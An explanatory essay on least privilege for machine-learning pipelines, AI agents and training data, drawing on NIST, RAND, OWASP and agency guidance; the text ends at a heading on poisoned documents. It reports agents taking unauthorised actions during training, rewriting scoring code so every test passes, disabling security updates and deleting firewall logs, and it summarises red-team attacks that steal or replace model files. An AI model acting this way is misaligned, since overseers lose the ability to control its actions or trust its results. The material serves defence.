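# Least privilege and access control for machine-learning training pipelines and general-purpose models

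## What least privilege means and what a training pipeline contains

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each person and program should have only the rights its job requires. If a clerk makes a mistake, or a thief steals the clerk's password, the harm is then limited to what the clerk could access. The rule dates from the 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and kept their files on it. It now also applies to machine learning, where developers gather large collections of data, run programs that turn the data into a model, store the model in files, and open it to users whose rights may differ widely.

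*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of least privilege. It covers computers whose users should not all have the same authority, which is a fair description of most companies' AI systems today. Its vocabulary is still in use, though a few terms have changed.

### Identities, resources and rights

An identity is anything that a system can recognise and grant rights to, such as a person with a login, a program that runs every night, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating other software). Saltzer and Schroeder call it a "principal" and describe it as the unit of accountability. An investigator can trace an action only as far as the identity used to perform it, so if ten programs share one login, the investigator cannot tell which of them acted.

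A resource is anything worth guarding, such as a file, a dataset, a machine or a stored model. A right is permission for one identity to take one kind of action on one resource, and reading, writing and running are separate rights. In the 1975 paper's airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might deny the list to the reservation agent so that a police request for it must go to the right level of management.

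The same paper pictures protection as a wall around each resource, with one door and a guard. The guard must establish who is at the door (authentication) and then whether that identity may come in (authorisation). There are three common arrangements for what the guard consults when deciding on authorisation.

With an access control list, or ACL, the guard checks a list attached to the resource that names the identities that may use it. The list on a payroll spreadsheet might let two clerks read and write and one auditor read. Lists are easy to understand but tedious to maintain, since a clerk who changes department may appear on thousands of them. Role-based access control reduces this work by letting an administrator give rights to a role, such as "payroll clerk", and then add people to the role or remove them. Attribute-based access control grants access without naming people. Hu, Ferraiolo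 and colleagues (2014), in the US government's guide to the method, define it as a decision that weighs the attributes of the identity, the resource, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. A hospital could have a policy that a nurse may read the records of patients on her own ward during her shift. Not having to keep a list of which nurses may see which patients saves a great deal of clerical work, but it also makes it harder to see who can open which records.

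A short access list can understate how many people could reach a file. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that answering "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" takes more than checking whether O'Hara is on the list. One must also check whether he may change the list, and whether he may change who is allowed to change it. Similarly, even if a training job has very few rights, everyone who can edit its code can use them.

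### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Four matter most here, including least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the rights they need. A torch app on a phone needs to switch on a light. If it can also read the owner's contacts, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the app may be able to read them too. Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that when someone misuses a right, investigators have fewer programs to examine, because fewer programs held it. The military rule of "need to know" is the same idea applied to people.

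Fail-safe defaults means that nobody has access until someone gives a reason to grant it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose a new shared document is private until its owner adds readers. If the owner forgets a colleague, the colleague will soon complain. But if the document is open to everyone except the people on a blocklist, and the owner forgets to list someone, that person has no reason to mention it and the mistake may last for years.

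Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every resource, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Programmers are often tempted to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, which can let someone keep access after it has been revoked. For example, if an administrator removes an employee from a shared folder at noon, a laptop that relies on that morning's check will keep opening the files all afternoon.

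Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one. For example, a company that pays large invoices online can have one employee enter each payment and another approve it, so that a single error, trick or dishonest person is not enough to move the money. The paper credits Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applies to computers, and cites bank deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as existing uses.

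Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs a second look, but may turn out to be acceptable. This matters for machine learning, where several of the principles are hard to satisfy completely.

### Which way information may flow

An ACL controls who can open a file but not what they do with its contents. Saltzer and Schroeder called controlling that use "putting strings on information" and found that few systems attempted it. One that did, ADEPT, tracked the secrecy of everything a program had read and gave the program's output the highest label among its inputs.

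Two models from the same decade turned the idea into general rules. The first, which protects secrecy, began with Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). In its finished form, an identity may not read anything above its own secrecy level or write to anything below it, so secrets do not flow down. Ken Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, applies the reverse rule to trustworthiness. An identity may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy, so untrusted data does not flow up.

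The ban on writing down stops a faulty or tampered program from copying a secret file into a public one, even if the person running it would know better than to publish secrets. Biba's model restricts reading and writing by level of trust instead. Young's university lecture slides, *Modeling Integrity*, express this as two inequalities. An identity *s* may read a resource *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*), and may write to it only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*), where *i* is the level of trust. Replacing trust with secrecy and reversing both inequalities gives Bell and LaPadula's rules.

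### The stages of a training pipeline

A model is a large mathematical function, and training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights. The weights usually start out random. The training program feeds in a batch of records, compares the model's output with the right answer (for a language model, the word that came next), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. By the end, each weight is the result of many small shifts from across the dataset. The program also saves copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that the developers don't lose the whole run if it crashes.

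This step is part of the training pipeline, a chain of jobs in which each job reads the output of earlier ones. Organisations divide the pipeline into stages differently. The US standards agency NIST (2026) distinguishes only training, deployment and maintenance in a draft of its planned security controls for AI. A finer division shows more clearly what each job accesses.

| Stage | What it reads | What it writes |
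|---|---|---|
| Collection | Websites, company databases, document stores, records of earlier use | Raw copies, ideally with a note of where each came from |
| Cleaning | The raw copies, filtering rules, labels from human reviewers | A finished dataset without duplicates or broken records |
| Training | The finished dataset, the training code and its settings, sometimes the weights of an existing model | Checkpoints and a log of the run |
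| Testing | A checkpoint and a set of test cases that training did not include | Scores and reports |
| Registration | The chosen checkpoint and its scores | An approved version in the model registry, the store from which models go into use |
| Deployment | The approved version, users' requests, sometimes documents that help with an answer | Answers, and records of use |

The last row of the table feeds into the first. One example system in NIST's draft scans résumés to predict which job applicants will succeed, and its owner updates the model after interviews and hires. Anyone who can submit a résumé therefore has indirect write access to the training data.

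When a training job reads both confidential personnel files and pages from the open web, Bell and LaPadula's rule requires the resulting model to carry the confidentiality label of the personnel files, and Biba's requires it to carry the integrity label of the web pages. The model is therefore as secret as its most secret source and as trustworthy as its least trustworthy one, so few people may use it and no important system may rely on it. Both rules allow the training run, but together they make the model nearly useless, and developers who pool their data have to find a way around these restrictions.

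An organisation can start with a model that someone else has trained, rather than with random numbers, and fine-tune it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) defines fine-tuning as continuing the training on a smaller dataset chosen for the task. A software company might fine-tune a model on its own code so that the model completes its programmers' code in the company's style. The training stage in the table then reads the existing weights as well as the new data, which is often the most sensitive data the organisation owns.

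With either kind of training, the owner wants the model to generalise, meaning to perform well on inputs that were not in the training data. A spam filter, for example, is more useful than a list of known spam because it also catches new spam.

### Three meanings of "privilege"

Once a model exists, "privilege" can refer to three different things, and the literature uses the word, or the idea, for all of them.

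One sense of privilege is an identity's rights over data and files. NIST uses this sense in its draft when it asks organisations to identify the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines. Everything in the table's right-hand columns is an ordinary resource that ordinary access control can cover.

Another is the information that a model has absorbed. Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, describe an employee, Bob, who has no access to his company's personnel data. The company fine-tunes a model on its internal documents, including the personnel data, and gives Bob the model. He can now learn the pay policy by asking the model questions, perhaps without meaning to, even though he never opened the personnel folder and every file's ACL worked as intended. The model can leak restricted information without reproducing a document word for word, since it may paraphrase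 what it has generalised from the records. Bhatt and colleagues write that such training "flattens internal data silos". *FlexOlmo* (2025), a paper on training with restricted data, describes a standard practice in which developers gather all the data in one place and decide once what to include. That decision then applies to every later user, whatever their access rights.

The remaining sense concerns the abilities that a user can reach through the model. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, observe that providers typically serve all users and requests through a single access point, with the same model weights behind it. They define privilege as the part of the model's internal computation that a given request can reach, and they want to grant each request no more than it needs. Their motivating case is a safety exercise in which a language model gave simple instructions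 for cultivating the bacterium that causes plague. Another of the 1975 principles, least common mechanism, also applies here because all users share one set of weights. Under this principle, designers should minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that any shared mechanism is a possible path for information between users and has to satisfy every one of them.

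A system can satisfy least privilege in one of these senses and violate it in another. A model trained only on public text contains no company's secrets but may still be able to explain how to grow a pathogen. A small model fine-tuned on salary records may tell Bob what his manager earns, even if it has no dangerous abilities. The file permissions could be correct in both cases.

### The question for a model that must generalise

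When NIST announced its plan for AI security controls in August 2025, the technology journalist John K. Waters asked in *NIST's New AI Security Controls* how one applies access controls to a training pipeline, and what "least privilege" means for a model that has to generalise across diverse inputs. He did not answer either question, but he wrote that a recommendation engine might need broad access to data to work well, and that the same access gives attackers a way in.

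The pipeline question concerns jobs and files, which security engineers have handled for decades. The question about the model is stranger, because applying least privilege requires someone to define the job before anyone can determine the least access it needs. This is easy for a payroll program, since a list of the files it must read and write would fit on a page.

Least privilege is hard to apply to a general-purpose model for three reasons. Developers do not know in advance which data will be useful. Training mixes the records together in the weights, so no separate part of the model corresponds to a file with an access control list. Finally, nobody can list all the inputs the model will have to handle.

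## Deciding which people, jobs and AI agents get which rights

An organisation can answer the pipeline half of Waters's question by listing its resources and identities and recording which identity needs which right. It also gives every job its own identity, issues credentials that expire when the job ends, and splits steps between two identities when no single identity should perform them all. Much of the work goes into the two lists, because an organisation cannot restrict a login it has forgotten about.

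### Listing the resources and identities

The datasets, checkpoints and registry go on the list of resources first. The things that control them are easier to forget, such as the training code, job settings, machines, logs, and the passwords and keys that jobs use. In its draft controls for AI, NIST also lists machine-learning libraries, the data pipeline's configuration and the model's configuration files among the parts that an organisation should track.

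A company can list its employees from the payroll, but its programs are harder to list because an engineer can create a login for one in a minute and then leave the company. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents, advises organisations in slides for a NIST workshop to catalogue their machine identities before an incident. His list includes service accounts (logins for programs), execution roles (sets of rights that a cloud machine takes on while it runs a job) and API keys (long passwords that a program sends with each request). It also includes delegation tokens, which let one identity act for another, and chains of trust between services. For example, if a data-cleaning service accepts any instruction from a scheduling service, anyone who controls the scheduler can alter the clean data, even if they aren't on the data's own access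 list.

The list also needs to include some outsiders. When a company trains its model in a rented data centre, the operator's administrators may be able to reach the machines and disks. NIST has drafted separate guidance on AI data centres and took comments on it until 25 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft divides responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners, with the most emphasis on operators.

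### Writing the access matrix

An access matrix is a table with a row for each identity and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the identity's rights over the resource. A column is the resource's access control list (ACL), and a row shows what an attacker would gain by taking over that identity.

In a hypothetical pipeline with six jobs and six stores, the engineer gave all the jobs one shared role that can read and write every store. Together, the jobs have 72 rights (6 jobs × 6 stores × 2 rights). To find the minimum, the engineer determines which rights each job would fail without.

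| Job | Raw data | Clean data | Checkpoints | Tests | Results | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | write | | | | | |
| Clean | read | write | | | | |
| Train | | read | read, write | | | |
| Evaluate | | | read | read | write | |
| Register | | | read | | read | write |
| Deploy | | | | | | read |

The table contains 13 rights, so the other 59 were unnecessary. The training job reads checkpoints as well as writing them so that it can resume after a crash. No job writes to the test store, since a person prepares the tests under their own login.

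Under the shared role, an attacker who took over the collection job could read every dataset, copy every model and replace the version in use. The new matrix limits that attacker's direct access to writing raw data, but bad records can still pass through cleaning and training into the model, an attack called data poisoning. Data from the collection job can affect every store except the tests. The matrix records only what each identity can do directly, so the engineer has to trace indirect effects from job to job.

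A count of rights also doesn't show how much damage each one could do. Anyone or anything that can write to the registry can choose which model customers get, whereas read access to the results reveals some test scores. A company that cannot fix everything at once should therefore start with the rights that could do the most damage.

### Which rights were enough to do harm

In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins gives evidence of which rights those are. He works for X-Force Red, an IBM team that clients hire to attack their systems and find weaknesses, and he describes the team's attacks on the environments where clients train models. Four of the attacks were on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. He states the minimum rights needed for three of them. For the fourth, in the last row of the table below, he describes only the access that the attackers used. The last column shows which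 jobs in the invented company would hold a comparable right.

| Rights the attackers held | What those rights allowed | Jobs with a comparable right |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to the service and to file storage | Copying registered models | Train, evaluate, register, deploy |
| Read-only access to the service, read and write access to storage | Replacing a registered model's file with one that ran the attackers' code after deployment | Register |
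| Administrative access to the service | Taking control of the machines that run notebooks | None |
| Write access to the training code | Running commands on a training machine | None |

Anyone with read-only access to a trained model can steal its weights by copying the file. Administrators often treat this access as safe because a reader cannot break anything. Even in the minimal matrix, four of the six jobs can read a usable model. Least privilege cannot reduce that number, because testing or deploying a model requires access to it.

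The attackers replaced the model file by writing to the storage that held it, although they had only read access to the machine-learning service, which holds the registry of approved models. An access matrix that lists "the registry" as one resource would not show this difference, so it needs separate columns for the registry and the model files.

The minimum rights Hawkins lists are probably broader than the true minimum. He expresses them as Amazon's ready-made sets of permissions, but access to the one store that held the models would presumably have been enough. He also doesn't report how many clients were open to each attack, so his account shows what the rights permit but not how common the weaknesses are.

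### Why rights accumulate

Engineers soon learn of a missing right because a job stops, but an unnecessary right causes no visible problem. Over the years, they therefore add missing rights without removing unnecessary ones.

Notebooks make this worse because they tend to accumulate passwords. A notebook is a document in which a data scientist writes code, runs it a piece at a time and sees the results underneath. Each new question may need another source of data, and the quickest way to connect one is to paste its password into the notebook. Few people delete the password afterwards, because an older part of the notebook might still need it. In one attack that Hawkins describes, a notebook contained a readable login for the server that tracked the company's models, and the team used it to copy them. He also reports that training machines frequently hold passwords for other systems in environment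 variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts. Anyone with access to such a notebook or machine gains the rights of every login stored on it.

Cloud providers' ready-made permission sets add to the problem. Providers write them before they know what customers will name their data stores, so a set tends to cover every store of a given type. An engineer with a deadline picks the broad set that works on the first attempt and plans to narrow it later. By then other jobs may depend on it, and nobody is sure which permissions they use.

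### Giving each job its own identity

Removing unused rights from the invented company's shared role would achieve very little. The role has 12 rights, two for each store, and between them the jobs need all of these except the right to write tests. The trimmed role would keep 11 rights, so the six jobs would still hold 66 in total. This would remove only 6 of the 59 unnecessary rights. Removing the other 53 requires giving each job its own identity.

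By the same arithmetic, a badly designed system can pass a review of unused rights. The reviewer would see that a role uses 11 of its 12 rights and conclude that the role fits its work almost perfectly.

Separate identities also make the logs more useful. In the minimal matrix, at most one job writes to each store, so an investigator who finds a corrupt file among the clean data knows which job's identity to examine.

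Giving each job its own identity adds administrative work. A pipeline with six jobs needs six identities, so a company with 40 such pipelines would have 240. Most organisations can manage that many only if software creates the identities from a written template when someone sets up a pipeline and deletes them when it closes.

### Issuing credentials that expire with the job

People, jobs and AI agents prove their identity with credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens. Several of Hawkins's attacks begin with a credential that someone had left on a shared drive or in a public code repository. Anyone who finds a permanent key can use it until someone cancels it.

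With short-lived credentials, the scheduler starts a training job and confirms its identity to a separate credential service. The service looks up the job's row in the access matrix and issues a token containing the job's identity, rights and expiry time, with a digital signature that others can check but not forge. The job presents the token each time it opens a file, and the store refuses the request unless the signature is valid, the rights cover the request and the token hasn't expired. When the job ends, the scheduler stops confirming its identity, so the service issues no new tokens and the last one expires.

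Training runs can last for weeks, so the token should expire well before the run ends, and the job should renew it. If a run takes 21 days and each token lasts an hour, the job collects about 500 tokens, and a thief who copies one can use it for an hour at most. If an administrator withdraws a right, the job may also keep it for up to an hour. This falls short of complete mediation but is much better than a key that never expires.

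Shorter token lifetimes improve security but make the training run more fragile. If the credential service fails for longer than a token lasts, every job that depends on the service stops. Engineers usually have to choose a lifetime longer than the outages they expect but shorter than the time a thief would need to exploit a stolen token.

Developers working by hand are harder to cover because their work has no clear end. Hawkins recommends that they set expiry dates on personal access tokens, keep credentials in a password manager, and use a separate account for training systems. He would apply the same care to anyone who works with these systems as to a database administrator.

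### Splitting steps that one identity should not combine

Separation of duties applies the two-key principle to a whole process, so that no single person or program controls every step. The engineer decides which steps to split by looking for pairs of rights that would let one identity both do damage and hide it. A job that could write both checkpoints and results could produce a poor model and record high scores for it. A job that could write both results and the registry could fake a passing result and use it to register a model. An administrator who can change the matrix should not also be able to edit the log of changes.

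In the minimal matrix, each job writes to only one store, so neither of the dangerous pairs of job rights occurs. But an engineer who can edit the code of both the training job and the evaluation job holds the rights of both. The company can therefore require a second engineer to approve any change to the evaluation or registration code. This requires at least two people. For someone working alone, the best substitute is a log that someone else reads later.

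The training job can still write checkpoints after the evaluation job has tested one. It could therefore replace a good file with a bad one before registration, and the company would release a model that nobody had tested. To prevent this, the evaluation job can record a fingerprint of the file (a short number computed from its contents, which changes if they change) in its results. The registration job then recomputes the fingerprint and rejects the file if the two differ. Alternatively, the company can separate the right to create files from the right to overwrite them, and give the training job only the right to create them.

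### What NIST and RAND recommend

Official guidance covers parts of this procedure. NIST is preparing a series of overlays for AI, which adapt controls from SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of system. NIST's January 2026 outline contains a worked entry for AC-06, the catalogue's control for least privilege. In it, NIST suggests that organisations give training pipelines, the services that run models and the programs that monitor them "unique, non-shared identities", and limit service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects the rights of people and programs to change during a system's life, so a matrix written for training will be out of date by deployment.

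NIST only suggests that organisations "consider" assigning separate identities. The overlay leaves the text of the AC-06 requirement unchanged and adds only to the accompanying discussion. NIST does not include separation of duties, which has its own entry in the SP 800-53 catalogue, among the controls it proposes to adapt. However, it describes its list as incomplete and assumes that organisations already apply the catalogue's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance.

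The overlays are also late. NIST aimed to publish a draft for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the date to the quarter ending in June 2026. On 20 October 2026, that outline was still the newest document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). NIST had renamed the page because an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

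The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will break down. Volumes on generative AI, developers and agents are due later, and the one for developers matters most for training pipelines. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says this volume will connect the SP 800-53 controls to the agency's existing advice on developing generative models securely, including which model files need protection.

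RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* is organised by stage of development. For the training stage, it recommends that developers apply role-based access control and least privilege to model repositories and training environments, and isolate those environments from other systems. It links each control to the attacks it should make harder, such as data poisoning and model theft. For the evaluation stage, it recommends checking the model's code and test data for tampering. The introduction to that stage calls for strict access management, but none of the controls listed under it is an access control.

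Unlike NIST, RAND does not ask for a separate identity for each job. The invented company's original design uses a role, so an auditor who checked only for role-based access could approve it with all 72 rights in place. NIST's advice on non-shared identities would rule the design out and is more useful for pipelines than RAND's, even though it is unfinished. Jobs that share a machine may still be able to read one another's credentials even if each has its own identity, and RAND's advice on isolation covers this weakness.

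### Giving rights to AI agents that do pipeline work

An AI agent could perform any of the six jobs. A company might ask one to clean a dataset, or to start a training run and fix whatever breaks overnight. The agent needs the same row in the matrix as an ordinary program doing the same work, but mistakes in the row matter more because the agent chooses its own steps. If the row includes a right the job does not require, the agent may find a use for it on its first day, while a program that follows the steps its author wrote may leave it unused for years.

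In the spring of 2026, Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on access rights for AI agents. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (cited in Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*) gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere on the company's computers. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting the records that would reveal an intrusion.

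In what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, a trusted program uses its authority for someone who lacks it. One remedy is to let an agent use a right only when the person making the request also holds it. If *A* is the set of the agent's rights and *U* is the set of the user's, the request runs with *A* ∩ *U*, the rights in both. Suppose a cleaning agent may read raw data and write clean data, and an analyst may only read raw data. The analyst can ask the agent to summarise the raw records but cannot have it delete clean ones. The drawback is that users need rights of their own for everything they delegate. Administrators may respond by widening users' rights, which leaves staff, rather than the agent, with more access than they need.

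Each agent also needs an identity that nobody else can use. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers can steal an agent's keys when an organisation leaves them unchanged for long periods or shares them among several agents. TechInformed reports that their solution is to give each agent its own keys or certificates, keep a registry of trusted agents, and have services refuse any agent missing from it. Refusing unlisted agents again applies the principle of fail-safe defaults. When an agent creates further agents to handle parts of a task, each new agent should receive its own identity and no more rights than its parent had.

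Giving each agent its own credential also helps contain incidents, because cancelling that credential stops the agent everywhere and leaves the others running. An engineer can usually contain an infected computer by disconnecting it, but an agent may be working through several outside services at once. A May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants, discussed this difficulty and the need for better control of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

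The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Followed literally, this advice would rule out agents for most of the invented company's pipeline, since even the collection job can affect the final model. An organisation that uses agents more widely has even more reason to limit the rights in each agent's row.

### Limiting models that use tools during training

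Agents also act during their own training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring program rates each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. A model learning to use tools has to practise with them, so it may run code, open websites and change files during training.

Between July and October 2026, four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test such agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the first as limiting agents to the information,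 systems and tools that their intended tasks require. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies also tell developers to design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them.

The access matrix works here as well. A single training attempt might involve the following identities.

| Identity | What it reads | What it writes |
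|---|---|---|
| Agent | The task and its own workspace | Its own workspace |
| Network gateway | The agent's requests and a list of permitted addresses | A log of the traffic |
| Scorer | The finished workspace, the scoring code and the hidden tests | The score |
| Trainer | The record of the attempt, the score and the current weights | New weights |

The agent starts with no network access. Every request goes through the gateway, which forwards it only if the address is on the list. The October practices recommend this arrangement, along with machines that the developer discards after each run. One run then cannot leave files or passwords behind for the next. The agencies single out access that would let an agent copy the model's weights or run the model unmonitored, which is a good reason to keep the weights on a different machine from the agent's tools.

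An agent can often train on an imitation of a service instead of the real one. To teach a model to book flights, a developer can build an imitation airline website with invented passengers. The agent then needs no rights over a real airline's system, its mistakes do not affect real bookings, and the developer can reset the site after each attempt. If the task requires a real service, the developer can issue a credential that works only for that run. An agent learning to repair software, for example, might receive the right to change one copy of one code repository for two hours.

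The scoring code needs the strictest access controls. Suppose an agent must fix a faulty program and is scored by the number of tests the repaired program passes. If the agent can write to the scoring code, it can earn full marks by making the code report that every test passed. Reinforcement learning then makes this behaviour more likely, so a mistake in the access rules affects the trained model. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe the same tendency in agents already in use, such as one that keeps a computer running without interruption by disabling its security updates. The scorer should therefore run under its own identity, start after the agent has stopped, and write the score where the agent cannot access it. Read access also matters, because an agent that can see the hidden tests can write a program that passes them but fails on everything else.

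Logs need similar protection. The October practices call for monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, and for keeping agents away from the monitors and their records. The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that this list leaves out identity systems, which record what each credential did in the services it reached. The author has a commercial interest in the subject, but the objection is sound because an outside service keeps its own log, which an agent using the service normally has no right to edit.

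These limits apply regardless of why an agent misbehaves. An agent without the right to delete a log cannot delete it, whether it acts without instructions or follows hidden instructions from an attacker. The agencies' definition of a control incident covers only the first case, a distinction that investigators may need.

### Why training for broad tool use widens access

Developers want a model that can use tools it has never seen, and the obvious way to get one is to train it with as many tools as possible. Each tool comes with access rights, so trying to make the model generalise leads developers to give it more access.

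Giving each training run its own credential can remove much of the access that a shared role grants. For example, a training programme might have 500 tasks and 200 tools, with one run per task and four tools needed in each. If all the runs share one role, each can use all 200 tools, for a total of 100,000 permissions. If each run has its own credential, limited to the four tools it needs, the total falls to 2,000. The model still learns to use all the tools, because its weights carry what it learned in one run into the next.

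Limiting a model's tools helps less when training is also meant to teach it to choose the right one. A model that sees only the four tools it needs will not learn to pick them out from 200. The developer therefore has to offer some unnecessary tools, which contradicts least privilege as Saltzer and Schroeder defined it. Simulated tools reduce this conflict, since an agent can choose a fake payment system by mistake without moving any money. But a simulation contains only the situations its builder thought of, and developers who want a model to handle unexpected situations will be tempted to connect it to real tools.

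Open-ended research tasks are the hardest to restrict. Nobody can list in advance every website an agent will need to find out why a chemical plant failed. A stored copy of part of the web lets the agent read widely without sending anything out, but the copy goes out of date and will lack some relevant pages. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that agents differ from earlier language-model systems partly in their ability to pursue "underspecified objectives". When developers cannot specify a task closely enough, they have to guess at some of the rights the agent needs. The October practices advise organisations to start or resume a run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, which makes those leaders responsible for the guess.

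## Controlling who can read and write training data

Machine-learning teams usually can't keep developers away from sensitive records, because a model has to learn from real data. Most other software teams can give developers invented records to test with. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, points out that machine learning therefore puts sensitive data in the development environment, the reverse of the usual arrangement. It recommends dividing that environment into areas with different access rights, with engineers who process the data in one area and engineers who train models in another. Application engineers might be able to read the data but not change it.

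### Limiting access by dataset, row, column and purpose

Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts which patients will return within 30 days of going home. Its admissions table has 200,000 rows, one for each stay, and 40 columns, for a total of 8 million entries. If the model concerns only adults who had surgery, a row limit might leave 60,000 stays. A column limit might keep the 12 columns that doctors consider relevant. The training job could then read only 720,000 entries, or 9% of the table. The database can enforce both limits with a view, a filtered version of the table produced on request, so nobody has to maintain a second copy.

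A birth date, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may together identify a patient even after the name column is removed. Free text is harder to restrict. Doctors' notes mention names, relatives and other illnesses in no fixed place, so a column limit can only allow or block the notes as a whole. The hospital could instead mask the notes, replacing sensitive details with realistic invented ones. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and five other US and allied agencies, recommends masking where possible, but masking software can miss a name it doesn't recognise.

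The hospital can also attach a list of permitted purposes to each dataset. Anyone requesting access must state a purpose, and the system refuses the request if that purpose is not on the list. The list for the admissions table might include readmission research but not marketing. The database cannot verify how someone will use the rows it returns, so the hospital should tie each purpose to a particular job whose code a second person has approved. The purposes also need to be specific, because one as broad as "improving our models" would allow access to every dataset the hospital owns.

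### Letting a job read data that no person can browse

A stricter arrangement lets only the training job, running under its own identity, read the records. Engineers can submit code and receive scores but cannot view the records themselves. Where the hardware supports it, OWASP suggests confidential computing, which hides the data from engineers even while a program is using it.

An engineer who cannot open the table can still write a job that prints its rows to a log, so the hospital has to review the code and restrict what leaves the job. The trained model still has to leave the job, and it may reveal some of the records to its users. The NSA and its partners advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, which amounts to Bell and LaPadula's rule.

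The arrangement also makes faults harder to find. When a model keeps making the same mistake, the quickest way to find the cause is often to read the training records. They may, for example, contain dates in two formats.

### Samples, synthetic data and time-limited grants

Researchers usually need to explore a dataset before they can write a training job for it. A random sample of 1,000 stays would expose 0.5% of the hospital's records and be enough to find badly formatted dates. It would be much less useful for studying rare events. If one stay in 10,000 involves a particular complication, the full table contains about 20 cases, but the sample has a 90% chance of containing none.

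Synthetic data consists of invented records that statistically resemble the real ones. Engineers can use it to write and debug code without seeing any patient's details. But the generator reproduces only the patterns it has captured, so researchers using synthetic data may miss an effect that exists in the real records. A user or service account also has to read the real data to build the generator, and a generator that memorises records can leak them.

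When a project needs real records, a hospital can give a named researcher access that expires after two weeks, and log every query. Expiry does not erase copies the researcher has already made, so the hospital should provide a machine that blocks downloads, and delete its contents when access ends. A team could start with synthetic data, move to a sample once the code works, and request time-limited access only for questions it cannot answer with the sample.

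### Why researchers cannot name the useful data in advance

All these limits assume that someone knows which data the job needs. Let *q*(*S*) be the quality of a model trained on a set of sources *S*, and let *t* be the quality that the hospital requires. Under least privilege, the job should have access to only the smallest *S* for which *q*(*S*) ≥ *t*. But researchers generally have to train a model on *S* to measure *q*(*S*), and the training job has to read *S* to do that. If the hospital has 20 possible sources, there are 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, combinations to consider.

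Testing the sources one at a time would take only 20 runs but could give the wrong answer. Pharmacy records and discharge dates might each predict little, yet together they could show that a patient went home and never collected the medicine. Several sets may also tie for smallest, because two sources can contain much the same information. The hospital should then choose the least sensitive set.

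With a model that must generalise, then, researchers need broad access before they can find out how little the job requires.

### Narrowing the rights once experiments end

A security team might reply that the broad access can be temporary. Suppose the hospital's researchers use all 20 sources for 60 days and find that three are enough. The production job then reads only those three for the remaining 305 days of the year. If a source-day is one source open for one day, the total is 1,200 + 915 = 2,115 source-days, which is 71% less than the 7,300 if all the sources had stayed open. The reduction grows if the model stays in use for longer.

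The hospital gets the full benefit only if it trains a new model from scratch on the three sources. A model kept from the experiments has already learned from all 20, and revoking read access will not remove what it learned. The benefit also shrinks whenever the experiments have to resume. Treatments and patients change, so the three sources may no longer be enough next year.

A more basic problem is that researchers measure *q*(*S*) on a limited set of test cases. A source that adds nothing to the score may still have taught the model about a kind of patient who doesn't appear in the tests. The hospital can check for this in a readmission model by collecting more cases. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every input the model will receive, so its experiments can show that a source helps but can never quite show that the model doesn't need it. Narrowing therefore works well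 for a model with one defined task and less well as the range of tasks grows.

### Why adding a record can change the model

Anyone who can add records to a model's training data has some influence over what the model does, because each record shifts the weights slightly. Permission to add entries without altering the old ones is therefore a stronger form of write access for training data than for most files. Job applicants have this influence over the résumé scanner in NIST's draft, and spammers have it over an email filter that learns from messages users mark as "not spam".

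When a model is trained on the open web, far more people can write to its training data, including anyone who can publish a page or comment where a crawler (a program that copies web pages) will find it. Nobody vetted these people, so under Biba's rule the model has the same low level of trust as the web.

The developer can give the model a higher trust level by having a trusted program or person examine the pages and raise their level before training. Developers do roughly this when they clean web text and then treat it as fit for use. How much to trust the resulting model depends on what the cleaning catches.

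### How many poisoned documents are enough

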